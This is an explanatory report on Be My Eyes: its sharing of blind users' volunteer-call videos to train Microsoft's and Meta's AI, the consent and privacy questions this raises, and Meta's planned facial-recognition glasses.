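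In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to add facial recognition to its Ray-Ban glasses, possibly within the year. The feature, called "Name Tag" internally, would let wearers identify people and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant, according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026). Be My Eyes has announced that it will supply data for training Meta's AI.

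*For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) describes a Meta memo that proposed introducing the feature first to "attendees of a conference for the blind". The memo also suggested a wider launch when civil society groups would be busy with other concerns. Ariana Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls this use of accessibility a Trojan horse. The American Foundation for the Blind says the glasses help with accessibility "only by coincidence".

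In April, a coalition of more than 70 organizations asked Meta to drop its plans for face recognition in its smart glasses, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter. In June, WIRED found code for the feature in Meta's companion app. Horne (2026) explained in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the feature was not switched on, but that Meta had added core parts of it as early as January. Meta said it was only exploring the technology. It removed the code a day after WIRED's report, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

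Meta had not given up, though. In July its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that blind people's most common request was to know who was in the room with them. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes him as saying that they were not asking for a central database of faces, only "People I know". Bosworth has an interest in presenting the feature this way, but the request is believable, since anyone who has looked for a friend at a party can see why a blind person would want it.

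But that request supports a much narrower product than the one Aboulafia describes. She writes that Meta's feature might recognize people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, or anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Sighted people can't tell a stranger's name by looking at them, so equal access is a good argument for recognizing acquaintances but not everyone with a public account.

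Consent is also easiest to get from acquaintances. A blind user could ask friends and colleagues for permission, and the glasses could store only the faces of those who agreed. Some wearables for blind people, such as Envision's glasses, already identify specific faces, according to *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors*. Storing only the faces of people who agreed would not help with someone the user has met only once, but it would meet most of the need Bosworth described.

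Glasses that can identify strangers could also harm blind people. Aboulafia points out that blind passers-by can't see the small light that shows when Meta's glasses are recording. She adds that disabled people are more likely than others to experience stalking and violence from partners, which facial recognition could make easier.

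## Users' recordings, AI training and the company's part in policy debates

Be My Eyes records the calls between blind users and volunteers. It keeps the videos mainly for safety and quality control, and since 2024 it has also offered them to companies that train AI. It argues that disabled people rarely appear in AI training data, so models will serve them badly unless someone supplies better data.

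### Why the company wants to share calls

Be My Eyes (2024) announced the plan on July 26, 2024, the anniversary of the Americans with Disabilities Act. It compared AI to the early web, whose developers neglected accessibility, and said that more than 90% of websites still have inaccessible elements. The day before, its founder, Wiberg (2024), had told users in *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App* that AI was already producing biased accounts of blindness and even offensive language. He didn't think developers meant any harm, but said they had worked very fast and blind people had not had a chance to contribute their experience.

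There is some evidence that missing data is a problem. Microsoft's *Disability data* (2024) describes research on popular collections of captioned images, in which objects such as braille devices appeared less often than other objects and AI recognized them about 30% less accurately. There is also evidence that better data can help. Microsoft (2025) reported that speech recognition for people with non-standard speech had improved by up to 60%, thanks to a University of Illinois project that collects such speech.

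Volunteer calls seem well suited to training an AI to give blind people visual help. The user asks about something that may be badly lit or half out of the picture, and a sighted person answers or explains which way to move the phone. Participants in the Maryland study wanted that kind of guidance from Be My AI but did not get it.

The calls seem much less suited to curing prejudice. Most are about telling products apart, reading instructions or describing images, and a recording of someone looking for tomato soup probably won't teach a model to talk about blindness more respectfully. In every call a blind person asks a sighted one for help, so a model might even learn the stereotype of helplessness that Wiberg wants to correct. *Cripping AI* (2026), a paper on disability and AI, describes a broader worry among scholars and activists that many accessibility projects reinforce such prejudices.

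### The promises of July 2024

Until then, the company's terms had allowed it to share photos and videos for product improvement, research and AI training, though it said it did not normally share anything. It changed this policy in three ways:

- It would not share Be My AI photos or their descriptions for AI training, except in tests of new models, where testers would sign a separate agreement.
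- Any user could opt out of sharing videos, past and future, and still use the whole app.
- By January 2025 it would set a time limit for automatically deleting image data.

Be My Eyes said that the photos and descriptions were unlikely to be useful and might reinforce existing bias. This makes sense for the descriptions, because an AI wrote them, but not for the photos, which have the same unusual framing and lighting as the videos. Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Partners With Microsoft To Help Train AI Models* instead gives privacy as the reason, which is better, although a video of someone's kitchen, with sound, may well reveal more than a photo.

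Be My Eyes introduced the deletion rule slightly late, on February 5, 2025. It said it would delete photos and their descriptions after 30 days unless the user saved or shared them (Be My Eyes, 2025). Deleting photos also protects people who appear in the background. The company did not announce a similar limit for videos of calls, the data it shares with AI developers.

Be My Eyes also committed to four principles: transparency, user choice, strict limits on how partners use the data, and blind leadership. It would name its partners and tell users about significant policy changes. Partners would have to agree in writing not to use the videos for marketing or advertising, not to pass them to unaffiliated companies, and to delete them after training. The data would not include calls to companies' support lines or calls within Be My Eyes Groups.

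Under the last principle, the blind members of the board have "ultimate authority" over decisions about AI training and data. They can stop a deal, whereas ordinary consultation would only let them comment on it. But they are directors of the company, its users didn't elect them, and Be My Eyes didn't say in its announcement how many there were. Their approval can't replace the consent of the person in the video.

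NFB president Mark Riccobono praised the principles and urged other companies to follow them. His support is significant, but he is not impartial, because the federation had worked with Be My Eyes on a pilot of the tool with companies such as Hilton and Sony.

The biggest gap is that the company promises to delete personal information from a video's metadata (the details stored alongside it) but has not promised to remove it from the pictures and sound. According to the privacy policy, as a user quoted it on AppleVis that May, if someone says their name or shows a letter with their address, that information stays in the recordings the company stores and uses. Double Tap's description of the shared videos as "anonymized" is therefore too strong.

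### The deals with Microsoft and Meta

In spring 2024, a few months before the announcement, Buckley told the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast that companies had offered "millions of dollars" for the data. He said Be My Eyes would use it mainly to improve its own products, and that he didn't think he wanted to be in the data business. He was not comfortable licensing it to anyone who would pay, but he would consider sharing it with a partner he trusted to make technology more accessible. He first said there would probably be only one such partner, then spoke of two or three.

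Microsoft became the first partner on October 17, 2024. Be My Eyes agreed to supply videos of calls, which Microsoft would use to help its AI understand and describe scenes for blind and low-vision people (Be My Eyes, 2024). Under the terms, Microsoft could use the videos only for training, not marketing. Double Tap lists Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people, among the products that should benefit.

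The agreement with Meta followed on February 27, 2026, and also covered only videos. Be My Eyes said the videos would make Meta's glasses and other technology more accessible, but would also help Meta's models do better on "a number of general tasks". In its announcement, Be My Eyes ruled out using the videos for marketing or profiling.

Buckley has kept to the number of partners he gave, with two so far. Whether he is now in the data business depends partly on what they paid, which neither announcement mentions. The Meta deal is harder to reconcile with his remarks because it includes general tasks. Users who stayed in because Wiberg asked for help with inclusive AI had not clearly agreed to help Meta's models in general. In the company's defense, a model that understands video better will probably also be better for blind people, and it may be hard to train for one without the other.

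Buckley also made trust a condition, and Meta is a questionable choice by that standard. It has paid $2 billion to settle lawsuits in Illinois and Texas over collecting people's facial data without permission, according to Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses*. But Meta makes the glasses that many blind people already wear, so improvements to its AI would reach them quickly.

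Nobody seems to have published a measured result from either deal. The 30% gap in recognizing braille devices comes from research that Microsoft cited when it announced its deal, and the speech recognition gains came from other people's data. Microsoft's accessibility chief, Lay-Flurrie, later described several disability data projects in *AI in Action* but gave no result from the Be My Eyes videos. Companies seldom report how a single dataset affected a model, but these users were asked to share their calls for a public purpose, and it would be easy enough to keep some calls out of training and check whether the model's answers to them improved.

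### Opting out or opting in

Users had begun asking about training two months before the announcement. In *Be My Eyes and privacy* on AppleVis, blindpk (2024) asked whether people could opt out of having their Be My AI photos used to train models. According to the privacy policy, the AI provider might train on the photos, but according to the company's FAQ, it did not.

When a user called blindpk wrote to Be My Eyes, the company replied that it was not training AI on users' images but might in the future. It was storing the images, and the only way it offered to opt out was to delete the whole account. But another user, Tara, had asked the company to delete one photo, and it had deleted all of Tara's photos and left the account open. A third user asked Be My AI, which wrongly answered that photos were deleted at the end of the session. Someone quickly warned that an AI's answer about privacy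 terms was worthless.

Enes Deniz pointed out that blind people photograph things to find out what is there, so unlike sighted people, they can't first check a picture for private details. Tara thought they could usually keep their papers out of the way, and another user didn't care, saying that phones and social media give away far more. Others said they would use Be My AI less, and one of them, Magic Retina, resolved to avoid it and keep the app only for calls to volunteers. About five weeks later, the company announced that it would share the volunteer calls but not the photos.

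The new policy addressed some of these objections. blindpk welcomed it but still didn't understand why Be My Eyes stored photos at all, and in September was waiting for an explanation despite several reminders. The 30-day limit later resolved much of this complaint.

Users could now opt out of sharing videos through a personal link in Wiberg's email or by writing to the company, and from February 2025 with a switch in the app. "But we hope you will not opt out," Wiberg wrote. This was a fair way to ask, since he put the link right above the request. But under an opt-out policy, silence counts as agreement, even from people who never read the email. In May 2025, almost four months after the company set its 30-day limit, Indra (2025), in *concern with be my AI photo's privacy*, still asked how long the company kept photos. Indra is only one person, but plenty of people miss privacy notices.

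A company that wants AI to reflect all blind people has a good argument for opt-out. Under opt-in, the dataset would be much smaller, and the people who agreed would probably be more confident with technology than the average user. Their calls might leave out the users who struggle most.

Opt-in still seems better for recordings like these. They often come from people's homes, and the person holding the phone can't see what the camera has caught. The opt-out covers past videos, but it may come too late, because deleting a video does not remove what a model has already learned from it. In *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan*, Mankoff and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about data that has reached the cloud. They want communication technologies to show users a clear message whenever the use of their data changes, and to make it easier to opt in or out.

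Be My Eyes already promises to ask for specific permission when it tests new AI models. It could also ask at the end of each volunteer call, when the user knows what the call was about and the volunteer can mention anything private that was in view. Be My Eyes handles more than a million calls a year, so if users agreed after 5% of them, it would get over 50,000 recordings.

### Calls that volunteers post online

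Be My Eyes is much stricter about volunteers who share recordings. In its April 2026 note, the company said such posts broke its terms of service and amounted to fewer than 0.002% of calls. A blind employee compared the practice to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know his whole life is on television. The company asks social media platforms to take the posts down, though some are slow and others never reply. It bans volunteers when it can match a post to an account.

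Be My Eyes also promised more monitoring and asked users to report posts they found. In Double Tap's *Balancing Kindness and Privacy*, Buckley discussed the response, which includes educating volunteers. These steps are sensible, but most of them come after the harm has happened. Lieberman (2022) had told a Senate committee that services such as Be My Eyes could not give "total assurance of privacy despite their best intentions".

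Posting a user's call to entertain people is clearly worse than using it to train AI under a contract that forbids further sharing, because strangers can watch the post and may recognize the person in it. But the posts are wrong partly because the blind person never agreed to them, and a user who missed Wiberg's email has not really agreed to the training either.

### Business ties to AI companies

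Buckley's company depends on some of the firms whose AI he discusses. Microsoft and Google have been customers, OpenAI is its supplier, and Meta is a partner. These ties give him a reason to speak well of the companies and to prefer voluntary partnerships to strict rules.

They don't show that he has done so against his users' interests. Be My Eyes publicly criticized the result when OpenAI blurred faces in 2023. Buckley has been more positive about Meta's plan for facial recognition. He said he had talked with Meta "for a year" about face-recognizing glasses for people with low or no vision, and called the technology "so important and powerful for this group of humans", according to the Oman Observer.

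By contrast, 64 civil society groups wrote in a letter from the Consumer Federation of America (2026) that the feature would endanger everyone, including people who never use Meta's products. Buckley's support suits a business partner, but it could easily be sincere, since Riccobono also said he would support offering the glasses to people at the NFB's convention. A better test would be how Buckley responded if a partner wanted something that most blind users opposed.

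### The public record on policy

In 2023 Buckley talked about lobbying regulators, and during the dispute over faces the company promised to work with regulators and blindness organizations. No public record has been found of what came of this, or of any testimony, formal filing or appearance at a government hearing on AI by Buckley or Be My Eyes. Private meetings or paid lobbying remain possible, but his known advocacy consists of speeches, interviews, company statements and talks with technology firms.

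The company's best-known appearance in Congress was in the testimony of a Microsoft witness, Jenny Lay-Flurrie, at a Senate committee hearing on disability and employment in February 2022, ten months before Buckley took over. InclusionHub covered it in *Be My Eyes Featured in U.S. Senate Committee Testimony*. Her written testimony, *Highlighting innovations, maximizing inclusive practices and overcoming barriers to employment*, mentioned Be My Eyes once, as one of the ways to reach Microsoft's support line for disabled customers. She did not discuss how Congress should regulate AI.

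Be My Eyes has had obvious chances to take part since then. The U.S. Access Board (2024), a federal accessibility agency, held three hearings on AI and disability that August, starting less than two weeks after the company announced its data plan. The board named Microsoft and the American Foundation for the Blind among the participants, but not Be My Eyes. It also accepted written comments until the end of October, so the company may have sent some.

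Blindness organizations have been more active. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Public Policy Comments* lists a December 2023 filing on how federal agencies use AI. The foundation's *February 2026 Comments on HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,735 adults, 1,070 of whom had a disability or medical condition. The American Council of the Blind (2025) and two other groups cited Be My Eyes as an example in comments to the Federal Communications Commission on video conferencing, but the company did not sign them. A small company may reasonably leave this work to organizations that represent blind people, but Be My Eyes has evidence they lack, such as how often calls and AI sessions fail, which regulators would probably find useful.

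### What other disability advocates want

The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, agrees with part of Buckley's diagnosis. In its *Statement for the Record* to a Senate subcommittee in March 2026, it said AI could pick up doctors' false assumptions about disabled patients. Like Be My Eyes, the council wants the data to include disabled people. But it asked policymakers to ensure this by reviewing AI in healthcare and establishing regulations "as needed," while Buckley has sought it through agreements with individual companies. The council's own research covered only clinical trials, and it was extrapolating to the rest of healthcare.

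The main advantage of rules is that they would reach companies that have no interest in a partnership, but they can be slow. Mankoff and colleagues call regulation necessary but expect it to be the "least effective" of their three remedies, behind research and innovation, because AI changes faster than legislation. Buckley, who has said that AI needs regulation, would probably agree with much of this. But Mankoff and colleagues also want standards for testing whether AI is accessible and unbiased, and they say developers should not deploy algorithms that put some groups at risk.

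They also favor open training data that disabled people can inspect and add to. Only Be My Eyes and its chosen partners have access to the company's videos, so blind researchers can't check what the models are learning from them. Publishing recordings of people's homes would be a terrible idea, but the company could let a few outside researchers examine them under strict conditions, or release a small set from users who agree.

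They differ most in the kinds of AI they worry about. Buckley talks mainly about tools that blind people choose to use. Mankoff and colleagues also discuss AI that other people use on them, such as software that screens job applications. In one study they cite, ChatGPT usually ranked a résumé higher without disability-related awards than with them. Better video descriptions would not prevent this, and applicants may not know that an employer is using such software.
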